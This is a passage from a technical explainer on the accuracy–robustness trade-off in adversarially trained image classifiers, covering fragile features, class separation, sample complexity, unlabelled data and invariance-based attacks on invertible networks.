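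The control datasets were built the same way, but by attacking an adversarially trained network. Networks trained on them did poorly on the original test images, as expected if the robust network did not use fragile features.

Fragile features would also explain why an adversarial example made for one network often fools others, since networks trained on similar data should pick up similar features. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network architectures on the shifted-label dataset, and those that learned most from it were also fooled most often by attacks on the original ResNet-50.

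### Removing the fragile features

Ilyas and colleagues also tried roughly the reverse, building a dataset meant to contain only robust features. For each training picture x, they took an unrelated picture and adjusted its pixels until its activations in the last hidden layer of an adversarially trained network matched those of x. They gave the result x's label. Features that the robust network ignores should then not help a network predict the label. They trained a new network on these pictures without adversarial attacks. The table gives its accuracy on the original CIFAR-10 test set.

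| Training | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy, ℓ2 radius 0.25 | Robust accuracy, ℓ2 radius 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original pictures | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original pictures | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Ordinary, pictures rebuilt from a robust network | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Ordinary, pictures rebuilt from an ordinary network | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

Ordinary training on the rebuilt pictures gave a fair amount of robustness, so fragility depends on the data as well as the training method. But the new network was much less robust than the adversarially trained one. Ilyas and colleagues found that its robust accuracy at the smaller radius was 77.33% on its training pictures, 62.49% on new pictures rebuilt in the same way and 48.27% on ordinary test pictures. They attribute part of the gap to poor generalisation and part to the difference between rebuilt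 and ordinary pictures.

### Replications and rival explanations

In 2019 the online journal *Distill* published comments on these experiments from several research groups. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), a philosophical paper, reports that even initially sceptical groups replicated the results and largely extended them.

In *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) repeated the random-label experiment on five sets of small medical images, with ℓ∞ changes of 4/255. On PathMNIST, a set of tissue images, the network trained on wrong labels reached a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on each class) of 59.24%, where guessing gives 11%. The balanced accuracy on a two-class pneumonia task was 81.62%.

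Mouton and colleagues also trained networks adversarially on the correct labels. This lowered balanced accuracy from 88.55% to 76.08% on PathMNIST and from 82.90% to 72.60% on OctMNIST, a set of retinal scans. The losses across the five sets ranged from about 2 to 12 points. But on blurred, noisy or otherwise degraded images, the adversarially trained networks did better on every set except the pneumonia one. On degraded PathMNIST images they scored 45.78%, against 24.89% for the ordinary network. Mouton and colleagues attribute the ordinary networks' failures to fragile features, but they did not compare adversarial training with training on degraded images, which they concede might shrink the difference.

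Some adversarial examples do not seem to involve fragile features. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (January 2026), Crawford, Khanna and colleagues reproduced the relabelling results on CIFAR-10 but argued that attacks also exploit what they call adversarial bugs, blind spots peculiar to one trained network. To tell the two apart, they trained four more copies of the attacked network, identical except for their random starting weights. An adversarial change probably alters a real feature of the data if it also shifts the copies' answers, and probably exploits a bug if the copies barely respond.

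At small radii, a sizeable share of the successful attacks on an ordinary network were bugs, and at larger radii most attacks altered fragile features. The two kinds also responded differently to random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes. Ordinary PGD examples kept the attacker's chosen label 95.1% of the time. Examples built not to fool the copies kept it 3.9% of the time, and the network returned to the correct label in 85.7% of cases. Adversarial training protected against bugs and also made the features harder to alter.

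Removing a bug should not reduce standard accuracy, because a bug does not help the network label ordinary pictures. The accuracy loss should therefore come only from the part of adversarial training that suppresses fragile features. Crawford and colleagues also repeated the rebuilt-dataset experiment and found a wider gap in robust accuracy than Ilyas and colleagues had. At an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, training on rebuilt pictures gave 2.0%, compared with 61.6% for adversarial training. Crawford and colleagues conclude that the rebuilt pictures still contain fragile features.

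Gorton and Lewis (2025) propose a more radical alternative in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*. Superposition is the idea that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions in its internal activity, so activating one feature slightly activates others. On ordinary inputs the interference is small because few features are active at once, but an attacker can activate many features a little so that the interference adds up on a chosen one. They argue that the relabelled pictures can teach a new network about the real classes because the changes contain interfering combinations of genuinely useful patterns.

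Their most direct evidence is a toy network that squeezes 100 features into 20 hidden units. Increasing superposition mostly made this network more vulnerable, and adversarial training reduced superposition. Nobody can directly measure superposition in a real network, so for a ResNet18 trained on ImageNet they used a proxy. They trained a second network to reconstruct the ResNet18's internal activity from a small number of features, and found that this worked better when the ResNet18 had been adversarially trained. They could not vary superposition in the ResNet18 to see whether its robustness changed, and they acknowledge that other causes may also contribute.

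If superposition is the main cause, robust training reduces accuracy because the network can store fewer features, and the loss would depend on the network's size. If fragile features are the main cause, a network of any size would lose accuracy without them, unless robust features alone could predict the label as well. Both explanations could be true. The shifted-label experiment is strong evidence that small changes can contain information about real classes. It does not show how much of the accuracy loss comes from no longer using that information, or rule out that a robust classifier could find the same information elsewhere. Ilyas and colleagues describe a task with fragile features in which a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier exists, though ordinary training does not find it.

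### How far apart the classes are

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) dispute that image data force a conflict between accuracy and robustness in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*. They call a dataset r-separated if any two examples of different classes are at least 2r apart, and they measured this distance in ℓ∞ on four image datasets, including SVHN, a set of photographs of house-number digits.

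| Dataset | Radius | Twice the radius | Smallest distance between training pictures of different classes | Smallest distance from a test picture to a training picture of another class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

The two closest CIFAR-10 training pictures from different classes differ by 0.212 in at least one colour value, or 54 of the 255 brightness steps. The usual attack can change each value by only eight steps. For each dataset, the smallest distance between classes is more than twice the attack radius, so no altered picture of one class could also be an altered picture of another. On MNIST, this distance is more than 0.6, so the same is true even at the radius of 0.3 that Mądry and colleagues used.

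Yang and colleagues had to remove a few examples. They removed three of SVHN's 73,257 training pictures, because one picture appeared twice with different labels and another was mostly noise. Restricted ImageNet had three pairs of duplicates and two very noisy pictures. No classifier, robust or not, can reach perfect accuracy if the same picture appears with two labels, so leaving such a picture out is reasonable.

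They then proved that r-separated data always allow a classifier that is perfectly accurate and robust at radius r. Let Dᵢ(x) be the distance from a picture x to the nearest member of class i, and let the classifier choose the class with the smallest distance. If x belongs to class y, then D_y(x) = 0, and for every other class j, Dⱼ(x) ≥ 2r. Now change x by at most r to get x′. By the triangle inequality, no distance can change by more than r, so

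D_y(x′) ≤ r ≤ Dⱼ(x′).

Class y is still the nearest, except for a possible tie when the change is exactly r. On CIFAR-10, after a change of 0.031, the correct class is at most 0.031 away and every other class is at least 0.181 away.

This classifier requires every member of each class, including the test pictures. A nearest-neighbour classifier uses only the training pictures and has no such guarantee. A new picture of a frog may be at least 0.220 from every picture of a truck and still be further than that from every training picture of a frog. The theorem shows that a suitable function exists, but not that training can find it. Yang and colleagues also constructed proof-of-concept neural networks that were both accurate and robust on some of these datasets.

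### From the benchmark to the true distribution

Together, the proof and the measurements show that accuracy and robustness need not conflict on these benchmark pictures at the usual radii. A classifier could label every CIFAR-10 test picture correctly and keep each label under perturbations of up to 8/255. Whether it would do as well on new pictures depends on the distribution they come from, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they measured only samples. They argue that if pictures of different classes sometimes lie close together, such pictures are too rare to turn up in the test sets.

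But a sample from the task of Tsipras and colleagues would pass the same test. Take 50,000 examples with d = 10,000 and η = 0.03. For any two examples with opposite labels, at least one of the 10,000 noisy weak features almost certainly differs by more than 4, while twice the radius is only 0.12. The sample is therefore separated by a wide margin, and the classifier from the proof would be perfectly accurate and robust on it. On new examples, the theorem of Tsipras and colleagues still limits any classifier with 99% standard accuracy to at most 19% robust accuracy. Random points in thousands of dimensions are almost always far apart in ℓ∞, so a large gap between sampled points is weak evidence about the distribution.

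Yang and colleagues also reply that the theorem applies only when the radius is at least 2η, and that typical radii are much smaller than the separation they measured. But η is half the distance between the two classes' average values of a weak feature, whereas the separation they measured is between individual examples. In the same worked example, the class averages are 0.06 apart in each weak feature, while individual examples are more than 4 apart. Measuring distances between images therefore doesn't show whether many faint differences between class averages add up to something useful.

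Overlapping classes do not always create a conflict between accuracy and robustness. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) gives formulas for two classes that follow normal distributions with means μ and −μ and the same spread in every direction, under ℓ2 changes. The classes overlap, so the data are not r-separated for any r. When both classes are equally common, the most accurate classifier is sign(x · μ), and it is also the most robust one as long as ε is smaller than the length of μ. When one class is more common, the most robust classifier favours that class more than the most accurate classifier does.

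The conflict returns when the spread is uneven. Suppose one direction has mean 1 and variance 1, and another has mean 0.1 and variance 0.01. Each is equally informative, since the mean is one standard deviation from zero in both. The most accurate classifier weights a direction by its mean divided by its variance, so the narrow direction gets a weight of 10 and the wide one a weight of 1. But an ℓ2 change of 0.2 is enough to carry an average example across to the other class's mean in the narrow direction, while the wide one takes a change of 2. Ilyas and colleagues proved that, for small radii, adversarial training behaves as if each variance s were

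s/2 + c + √(cs + s²/4),

where c grows with the radius. With c = 0.1, the wide variance rises from 1 to 1.19 and the narrow one from 0.01 to 0.137. The weights become 0.84 and 0.73, so the classifier relies much less on the narrow direction and is less accurate on unaltered examples.

Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, study robust classifiers whose boundaries can take any shape. For two classes, they prove that such a classifier's boundary stays within a distance of order √ε of the most accurate classifier's boundary, or of order ε when the latter is regular enough. A small shift in the boundary can still greatly reduce accuracy if many examples lie near it, as they do in the task of Tsipras and colleagues.

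People seem to classify photographs both accurately and robustly, which is the usual reason to expect that a classifier could too. Tsipras and colleagues reply that people are less accurate than networks on some benchmarks, possibly because the networks use fragile features that people ignore. If they are right, robustness may conflict with accuracy only above the human level. They add that even if a perfect robust classifier exists, networks that depend on fragile features will lose accuracy when robust training stops them from using those features. Yang and colleagues instead attribute the loss of accuracy to the training methods, chiefly because robust networks do much worse on new pictures than on their training pictures.

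## Limits set by the model class and the amount of data

Even if a task has a classifier that is both accurate and robust, training may fail to find it. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity*, lists three possible reasons: learning it may take more examples than we have, it may take more computation than we have, or the classifier may be more complex than any in the family we are searching. He then constructs tasks in which the need for complexity is enough to cause a conflict between robustness and accuracy.

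### When simple classifiers cannot be robust

In one of Nakkiran's tasks, the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and each feature independently equals y with probability 0.51 and −y otherwise. A linear classifier predicts the sign of a weighted sum of the features. With 10,000 features and equal weights, the average of the features has mean 0.02y and standard deviation about 0.01, so the classifier is right about 97.7% of the time.

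If an adversary can change every feature by up to 0.5, the average moves from 0.02 to −0.48 and the classifier is almost always wrong. Using fewer features improves robustness only by lowering standard accuracy. A classifier that uses one feature is right 51% of the time, with or without the attack, because a change of 0.5 cannot flip the sign of a single feature. With three features, standard accuracy rises to 51.5%, but under attack the total keeps the correct sign only if all three features match the label, which happens 13.3% of the time.

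A classifier that rounds each feature to the nearer of +1 and −1 before adding the results is both accurate and robust. Rounding removes any change smaller than 1, so the classifier is right 97.7% of the time even under attack. In the task of Tsipras and colleagues, by contrast, no classifier of any kind has both properties.

For linear classifiers whose weights are all 0 or 1, Nakkiran proved that

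robust risk + (standard risk)^γ ≥ 1,

where γ is a constant that depends on the radius ε but not on the number of features. Consider a classifier that adds up k features. It is certainly wrong when all k are wrong, so its standard risk is at least 0.49^k. To survive the attack, the average of the k features must exceed ε, although its expected value is only 0.02, and the probability of that is at most exp(−k(ε − 0.02)²/2). Both quantities shrink exponentially in k, so the chance of surviving is at most a fixed power of the standard risk. For ε = 0.5 the argument gives γ ≈ 0.16. A classifier with a standard risk of 1% then has a robust risk of at least 52%, and one with a standard risk of 0.01% has a robust risk of at least 77%.

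Morris and colleagues cite the formula as a result about linear classifiers in general, but for arbitrary weights Nakkiran proved only that the robust risk stays above some positive constant.

Rounding works in this task because every feature has only two possible values. Another of Nakkiran's tasks has no such simple fix. Each example consists of n random bits and one extra number. The label is g(bits), where g is a function with no shortcut, such as a random lookup table, and the extra number is ε times the label. A trivial classifier that uses only the extra number is always right on clean examples. An adversary can erase that number, and the classifier must then compute g, which takes time exponential in n. For 100 bits, the table has about 10³⁰ entries. Nakkiran acknowledges that such a function is unlikely to occur in nature, and suggests that a more realistic case is a function that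 is merely too hard for networks of a given size.

These constructions prove that robustness can require more complexity, but not that it does for photographs. Mądry and colleagues found that very small networks could learn MNIST with standard training but gave the same answer for every input after adversarial training, which is evidence that robustness sometimes requires more complexity in practice.

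Size may not be the only obstacle, because training tends to favour simple functions. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) tested this with artificial data in which some coordinates separate the classes in a simple pattern and others in a more complex one. At small radii, adversarial training produced wide two-layer networks that were robust using only the simple coordinates. At larger radii, a perfectly robust classifier has to use both kinds, and adversarial training produced networks with 50% accuracy, no better than guessing.

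In *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025), networks adjusted to be more biased toward complex functions were generally more robust to gradient-based attacks, including PGD. Against Pixle, which uses only the network's scores, a stronger bias toward simple functions could still help. Some of the gain against gradient-based attacks could therefore have come from gradients that were harder for the attacks to follow.

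### Removing the limit on complexity

Morris and colleagues (October 2026) instead allowed the classifier's boundary to take any shape. They bounded the distance between the robust boundary and the most accurate one at order √ε in general, and at order ε if the most accurate boundary is smooth. These bounds come from balancing two kinds of loss.

The robust risk counts every mistake and also every correct answer within ε of the boundary, since an adversary can push those examples across. This favours a short boundary, and the effect grows with ε. But if the boundary differs from the most accurate one, the classifier picks the less likely class in the region between them. Morris and colleagues assume that the more likely class's advantage there grows at least in proportion to the distance from the most accurate boundary.

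Suppose the robust boundary strays furthest at some point, by a distance D. Reassigning a ball of radius r around that point to the more common class removes mistakes in proportion to D, but the ball's new edge puts more examples at risk, in proportion to ε/r. The classifier already has the lowest possible robust risk, so the reduction cannot exceed the increase, and D is at most of order ε/r. Next to a smooth boundary there is room for a ball of fixed size, so D is at most of order ε. Next to a boundary with corners, the proof uses a ball of radius D/2, so D is at most of order ε/D, and therefore at most of order √ε.

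The theorem limits the distance between boundaries, not the error rate, and it is hard to apply to images. In the smooth case, the distance bound is proportional to ε times the number of dimensions. For CIFAR-10 at the usual radius, that product is 0.031 × 3,072, or about 96. No two images are more than 1 apart in ℓ∞, so the bound is uninformative unless the remaining constant is tiny. The proof also assumes that examples occur everywhere, including between the classes, but Yang and colleagues found wide gaps between the classes in benchmark datasets.

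With a finite training set, the proof by Morris and colleagues requires on the order of ε^(−Cd) examples, where d is the dimension and C is between 1.5 and 3, because it needs examples in every tiny ball of the space. For CIFAR-10, this is about 10^6,900 images, even with C = 1.5 and ignoring constants. A model class large enough to contain the right classifier can therefore require an impossible amount of data to find it.

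### Fitting the training pictures but not new ones

Current networks are large enough to fit their training pictures robustly. On CIFAR-10, Yang and colleagues found that an adversarially trained network correctly labelled 99.84% of its unaltered training pictures, compared with 100% for an ordinary network. On test pictures, the figures were 83.51% and 93.81%. Almost all of the loss in standard accuracy therefore came from poorer generalisation to new pictures.

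The gap was even larger under attack, with 93% robust accuracy on training images and 44% on test images. This gap was below 10 percentage points on MNIST and on Restricted ImageNet (which had a much smaller perturbation radius).

Yang and colleagues tried to narrow these gaps with dropout, a standard technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training so that it cannot rely too heavily on any one part. The table shows their CIFAR-10 results with and without dropout. TRADES is a variant of adversarial training that adds a penalty to the ordinary loss for any difference between the network's outputs on a picture and on its worst altered copy. The mixed loss is a weighted sum of the losses on unaltered and altered pictures.

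| Training method | Dropout | Standard accuracy, test | Robust accuracy, training | Robust accuracy, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | no | 83.51% | 93.45% | 43.51% |
| Adversarial | yes | 85.20% | 87.12% | 43.07% |
| Mixed loss | no | 83.87% | 85.29% | 41.75% |
| Mixed loss | yes | 85.49% | 73.31% | 40.24% |
| TRADES | no | 84.46% | 91.23% | 48.58% |
| TRADES | yes | 84.69% | 78.81% | 52.32% |

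Dropout narrowed every gap between training and test accuracy, but mostly by lowering training accuracy. Robust test accuracy improved only for TRADES. Dropout helped more on SVHN, where it raised the adversarially trained network's standard accuracy from 91.68% to 93.05% and its robust accuracy from 54.17% to 57.90%. The robust accuracies come from a ten-step PGD attack, so the true values are probably lower.

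Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, found the same pattern in networks whose robustness can be certified. They used 1-Lipschitz networks, whose output can never change by more than the input does, so a large enough lead for one class guarantees robustness. One of these networks fitted the CIFAR-10 training set with almost perfect certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 1, but did poorly on test images. That radius is about seven times the 36/255 commonly used to test such networks.

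They also trained a single architecture twice, changing one setting in the loss. One version had 93.2% standard accuracy and no certified accuracy at a radius of 36/255, while the other had 76.8% and 61.7%. The architecture therefore did not prevent the network from being accurate or from being robust. Prach and Lampert caution that a network large enough to fit 50,000 images robustly may still be too small to do so for all the images it could encounter.

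### How many examples robustness takes

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, described a simple task in which one example is enough to learn an accurate classifier but not a robust one. The two classes follow normal distributions with opposite means, which the learner has to estimate.

Suppose each example has 10,000 features, each with a standard deviation of 5 and a mean of +1 or −1, depending on the class. The learner sees one labelled example and uses its values as the weights of a linear classifier, reversing the signs if the label is −1. On a new example, the weighted sum lies on the correct side of zero by 10,000 on average, with a standard deviation of about 2,550, so the classifier is right more than 99.9% of the time.

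An adversary who can change every feature by 0.5 can move the total by half the sum of the weights' sizes. The true pattern has weights of size 1, but when the learner uses a single example, noise raises their average size to about 4. The adversary can then move the total by about 20,000 and almost always fools the classifier. If the learner averages 25 examples, the noise in each weight falls from 5 to 1 and the average size falls to about 1.17. The adversary can then move the total by only about 5,800, and the classifier is still right almost every time.

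Schmidt and colleagues proved that, with noise scaled to the dimension d in this way, a number of examples proportional to ε²√d is enough for robustness. With fewer than about ε²√d/log d examples, no learning algorithm has an expected robust accuracy much above one half. Unlike the task of Tsipras and colleagues, this one has a classifier that is both robust and accurate, and a learning algorithm can find it with enough data.

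A model of the right form may not need the extra data. Schmidt and colleagues also studied a task with features of +1 and −1, much like Nakkiran's. Linear classifiers again needed many more examples to be robust, but when the features were rounded first, one example was enough for any radius below 1. MNIST pixels are nearly black or white, and adding a fixed thresholding layer to an MNIST network greatly reduced the number of images it needed. The same layer made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

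### Accuracy that is easy to learn and robustness that is not

The number of examples needed for robustness in Schmidt's task grows with the square root of the dimension. Prach and Lampert proved that in other tasks it can grow exponentially, a result they call "No Free Robustness". For any training set size, they construct a family of tasks in which a perfectly robust classifier exists and an accurate one is trivial to learn, but every learning algorithm has a robust accuracy below 51% on average.

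In one construction, each of 50,000 training examples has 22 features that are +1 or −1 at random. A table assigns a random label to each of the roughly 4.2 million combinations. A 23rd feature has a tiny magnitude δ and the same sign as the label, so a classifier that uses its sign is always right. However, an adversary with a budget of δ can set this feature to zero. A robust classifier therefore has to learn the table, but the training set covers at most 1.2% of it and gives no information about the rest.

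This resembles Nakkiran's task with the extra number, except that the hidden function is too irregular to learn rather than too hard to compute. The theorem describes a worst case, since photographs are much more regular than a random table. Similar pictures usually have the same label. Prach and Lampert therefore tested whether CIFAR-10 also has small features that predict the label well and large ones that predict it poorly.

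Researchers ranked the 3,072 directions in which CIFAR-10 pictures can vary according to how much the pictures vary along each one. They then removed some directions from the pictures and trained an ordinary network and a 1-Lipschitz network on what was left.

| Directions kept | Share of variance | Ordinary network, standard accuracy | 1-Lipschitz network, certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 72% | 43% | 31% |
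| 1–512 | 98% | 91% | 61% |
| 513–3072 | 2% | 85% | 9% |
| 1–16 and 513–3072 | 74% | 86% | 35% |
| All | 100% | 94% | 62% |

The last 2,560 directions contain only 2% of the variance, yet an ordinary network reached 85% accuracy with them alone. The certified network did no better than guessing, because a small change can erase the information in those directions. This is more direct evidence of fragile features in photographs than the relabelling experiments, since we know which directions the networks used. But the network trained on the first 512 directions was almost as accurate as the one trained on all of them, so the fragile directions mostly repeat information in the first 512.

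On subsets of CIFAR-10, each doubling of the training set added about five percentage points of certified accuracy. Prach and Lampert also proved that exponentially many examples are always enough when an ℓ∞-robust classifier exists, because with that many, a new picture will have a close neighbour of the same class in the training set. From the distances between CIFAR-10 pictures, they estimate that it would take at least 10³¹ pictures to make such neighbours common.

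### Correct examples that raise the error

A shortage of data explains why robust accuracy is low, but not why adversarial training lowers standard accuracy. In *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020) used a regression problem with three features to show that adding perturbed training examples can raise standard error, even when their labels are correct and they rule out wrong models.

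Suppose the true rule is y = 1·x₁ + 0·x₂ + 2·x₃, and the learner is trained on the single example (0, 0, 1) with the answer 2. Many sets of weights fit this example. The learner returns the one with the smallest Euclidean length, which is (0, 0, 2).

Now add the example (1, 1, 0) with its correct answer, 1. The smallest weights that fit both examples are (0.5, 0.5, 2). The first weight has moved closer to its true value of 1, but the second was exactly right at 0 and is now wrong. (The slightly altered copy (0.1, 0.1, 1), with its correct answer of 2.1, would have the same effect, because it also fixes only the sum of the first two weights.)

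Errors matter more in features that vary more. If the features are uncorrelated, and the average square is 1 for x₁ and 10 for x₂, the expected squared error was

1 × 1² + 10 × 0² = 1

before the extra example, and after it is

1 × 0.5² + 10 × 0.5² = 2.75.

In general, with true weights θ₁ and θ₂ whose sum is positive and average squares λ₁ and λ₂, the extra example raises the error exactly when

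λ₂(θ₁ − 3θ₂) > λ₁(3θ₁ − θ₂).

In the example, this inequality is 10 > 3. If both features had an average square of 1, the extra example would have halved the error.

The harm occurs because there are too few examples to determine the weights and because the learner's bias toward small weights doesn't match how much each feature matters. One more example, such as (1, −1, 0), would determine all the weights and remove the error. Raghunathan and colleagues suggest that something similar happens in neural networks, where fitting the altered copies near each training image can distort the function elsewhere. If so, the loss of accuracy should shrink as the training set grows, and they found that it did on CIFAR-10.

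Tsipras and colleagues found the opposite, that adversarial training did worse relative to ordinary training as the data grew. *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (2020) suggests how the two results could both hold. In its simple models, when the adversary is weak, the gap between adversarial and ordinary training first widens and then narrows as examples are added, so the two experiments may have covered different parts of the same curve. When the adversary is strong enough to change the correct answer, the gap remains even with unlimited data. However, the paper's experiments used only simulated data.

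### Unlabelled and generated pictures

Labelled pictures are expensive, but part of robust learning does not need labels. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019) split the robust risk into errors on unaltered pictures and changes in the network's answer under attack. A network can learn to avoid these changes using unlabelled pictures.

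Robust self-training applies this idea by training an ordinary network on the labelled pictures, using it to label a large unlabelled collection, and then training a new network adversarially on both. Raghunathan and colleagues proved that, for regression without noise and with unlimited unlabelled data, the resulting model's robust error equals its standard error, which is no higher than that of ordinary training.

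*Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2019) describes how to collect suitable pictures for CIFAR-10, a hand-labelled subset of 80 Million Tiny Images. Most pictures in the larger collection show other things, so a network trained to recognise the ten classes and an eleventh "none of these" class selected 50,000 further pictures per class, 500,000 in all. Raghunathan and colleagues used these pictures to train networks with the same architecture, a WideResNet-28-10, at a radius of 8/255, and tested the networks against a 20-step attack.

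| Training method | Unlabelled pictures | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | none | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| Adversarial | none | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| TRADES | none | 84.0% | 55.4% |
| Ordinary self-training | 500,000 | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| Robust self-training, adversarial | 500,000 | 91.8% | 58.5% |
| Robust self-training, TRADES | 500,000 | 89.7% | 63.1% |

The extra images raised the adversarially trained network's standard accuracy by 4.5 points and its accuracy under attack by 12.7 points. They also improved the ordinary network slightly. With the extra images, adversarial training lowers standard accuracy by 4.6 points, compared with 7.9 points without them.

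The loss in standard accuracy also depends on the type of perturbation. For small rotations and shifts, adversarial training on labelled images alone gave 95.0% standard accuracy, slightly better than the 94.6% of ordinary training, and robust self-training raised it to 95.8%.

More recent work replaces unlabelled photographs with pictures from diffusion models, which learn to turn random noise into images like those they were trained on. Prach and Lampert report that the best 1-Lipschitz network at the time, trained with a million generated pictures, reached a certified accuracy of 78.1% on CIFAR-10, compared with about 62% for their own network without extra data. Some of that difference may come from outside information, since the researchers filtered the generated pictures with a model trained on 940 million images. Prach and Lampert's own networks also improved with generated pictures,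 but the gains tapered off when the networks stayed the same size.

In the largest such effort for ℓ∞ changes, Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network on 500 million generated images. Its standard accuracy of 93.68% is still 2.7 points below the 96.4% that a much smaller ordinary network reached with half a million unlabelled photographs.

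## How ordinary training leaves networks blind to relevant changes

Even networks with only ordinary training give the same answer after many changes to an image, including some that alter what it shows. To find such changes, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues built a network that runs backwards as well as forwards (*Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, 2018).

Their main tool is the pre-image of an output, the set of all inputs that produce it. For a one-layer network that computes 2a − b, the pre-image of 0.8 is the line 2a − b = 0.8, which includes the inputs (0.6, 0.4) and (0.7, 0.6). In a deep network, one can take the pre-image of a label, of the full list of class scores, or of the activations at an inner layer. Each of these sets lies inside the one before it, because two inputs with the same activations at one layer have the same activations at every later layer.

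Large pre-images are unavoidable because the network reduces a picture, which consists of 150,528 numbers at the usual ImageNet size, to 1,000 scores. They are also useful, since a dog photographed in dimmer light should still get the label "dog". A pre-image becomes a problem when it contains pictures with different true labels.

### Running a network backwards

An ordinary network can discard information at every layer. A ReLU, for example, turns both −1 and −3 into 0. Jacobsen and colleagues instead used only steps that have an exact inverse. One such step splits its input into two halves, a and b, leaves a unchanged and adds a learned function t(a) to b. If a = 2, b = 3 and t(2) = 5, the output is (2, 8). Because a is unchanged, one can compute t(2) again and subtract it from 8 to recover b. This works however complicated t is.

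The final output therefore has as many numbers as the picture. The classifier uses one of these numbers per class as its scores (z_s) and ignores the rest (z_n). On ImageNet, the network's top-1 error (the share of validation pictures whose highest-scoring class is wrong) was 29.5%, compared with 24.7% for a ResNet-50 and 30.4% for a ResNet-18.

Jacobsen and colleagues then combined two pictures, A and B, in a procedure they call metameric sampling. They ran the network forwards on both, kept the scores of A and the ignored numbers of B, and ran the network backwards on the combination:

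x_met = F⁻¹(z_s of A, z_n of B).

The new picture looks like B but gets exactly the same scores as A for all 1,000 classes, because running the network forwards returns the numbers the picture was made from. On both MNIST and ImageNet, Jacobsen and colleagues could combine almost any image content with any set of scores. The ImageNet results look close to natural photographs, though some have coloured artefacts. They judged this by eye and report no test with other people.

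They repeated the attack on an ordinary ResNet-152 to check that the unusual architecture was not responsible. This network has no exact inverse, so they adjusted one picture's pixels by gradient descent until its 1,000 scores nearly matched another picture's. Although they set no limit on the size of the change, the picture again kept its own content.

The adjusted picture could also be seen as an ordinary, sensitivity-based adversarial example, because it has the same content as the picture it started from but the network labels it differently. Compared with the picture that supplied the scores, it is an invariance-based example, because its content is different but the network gives it the same label. Jacobsen and colleagues acknowledge that, without a limit on distance, the same picture can be either kind of error, depending on which picture it is compared with. The distinction matters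 when an attacker has to start from a particular input.

### Two spheres and ten ignored coordinates

Jacobsen and colleagues worked through such a case in their 2019 workshop paper. The task, devised by Gilmer and colleagues, is to decide which of two concentric spheres a point lies on, where the spheres have radii 1 and 1.3 in 500 dimensions. A good classifier checks whether the point's distance from the centre is above 1.15. The flawed classifier ignores 10 of the coordinates and computes the distance from the other 490.

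The omission hardly affects accuracy on randomly chosen points, because the 490 coordinates account for about 98% of a typical point's squared length. The classifier therefore measures a length of about √0.98 ≈ 0.99 for an inner point and 1.29 for an outer one. It places its threshold midway between the two groups in the training data, at about 1.13, and classifies nearly 100% of test points correctly.

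Suppose an attacker starts from a point on the outer sphere and must end on one of the spheres. The attacker shrinks the 490 coordinates the classifier uses until their length is 1.12 and stretches the 10 it ignores until theirs is 0.66. The total length is √(1.12² + 0.66²) = 1.3, so the point is still on the outer sphere, but the classifier makes a sensitivity error and places it on the inner one.

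Starting from a point on the inner sphere, the attacker leaves the 490 coordinates the classifier uses unchanged and scales up the ignored ones, raising their combined length from 0.14 to 0.84. The point's total length rises from 1 to 1.3, which puts it on the outer sphere. The length over the 490 coordinates is still 0.99, so the classifier makes an invariance error by still labeling the point "inner".

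The two attacks fail if their starting spheres are swapped. Any point on the inner sphere has a measured length of at most 1, so the classifier always labels it correctly. Moving an inner point along its sphere therefore cannot produce a sensitivity error, and moving an outer point to the inner sphere cannot produce an invariance error. Someone who ran only sensitivity attacks on inner points would conclude that the classifier had no flaw.

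Jacobsen and colleagues built that flaw in by hand, but training can produce a similar one. For the 2018 paper, they trained an invertible network on 500,000 points from spheres of radii 1 and 10 in 100 dimensions. It labelled every validation point correctly, yet metameric sampling revealed directions in which an inner point could move to the outer sphere without changing the network's classification. They also cite Gilmer and colleagues' finding that a network could ignore up to 60% of the relevant dimensions and remain almost perfectly accurate.

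### Why cross-entropy leaves evidence unused

Jacobsen and colleagues trace much of the problem to cross-entropy loss. Once a network can use part of the evidence in each training picture to give the right label a probability close to 1, using the rest can barely lower the loss.

They make this precise with mutual information, I(y; z), which measures how much uncertainty about the label y disappears when one learns z. With ten equally common digits, the most it can be is log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. Because an invertible network loses nothing,

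I(y; x) = I(y; z_s) + I(y; z_n | z_s),

where the last term is the information that the ignored variables add for someone who already knows the scores. Cross-entropy training increases I(y; z_s). If the scores come to hold all 3.3 bits, the ignored variables can add nothing, but they may still hold a second copy of the same 3.3 bits.

Jacobsen and colleagues trained a new classifier on MNIST using only the variables that the original network's class scores ignored. Its test error was 0.34%, slightly below the 0.39% of the original scores, so the ignored variables also contained enough information to identify the digits. If something damages the evidence that the scores depend on, the original network cannot use this information instead.

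### Penalising the evidence left over

Their remedy, the independence cross-entropy loss, adds a nuisance classifier D that tries to predict the label from the ignored variables:

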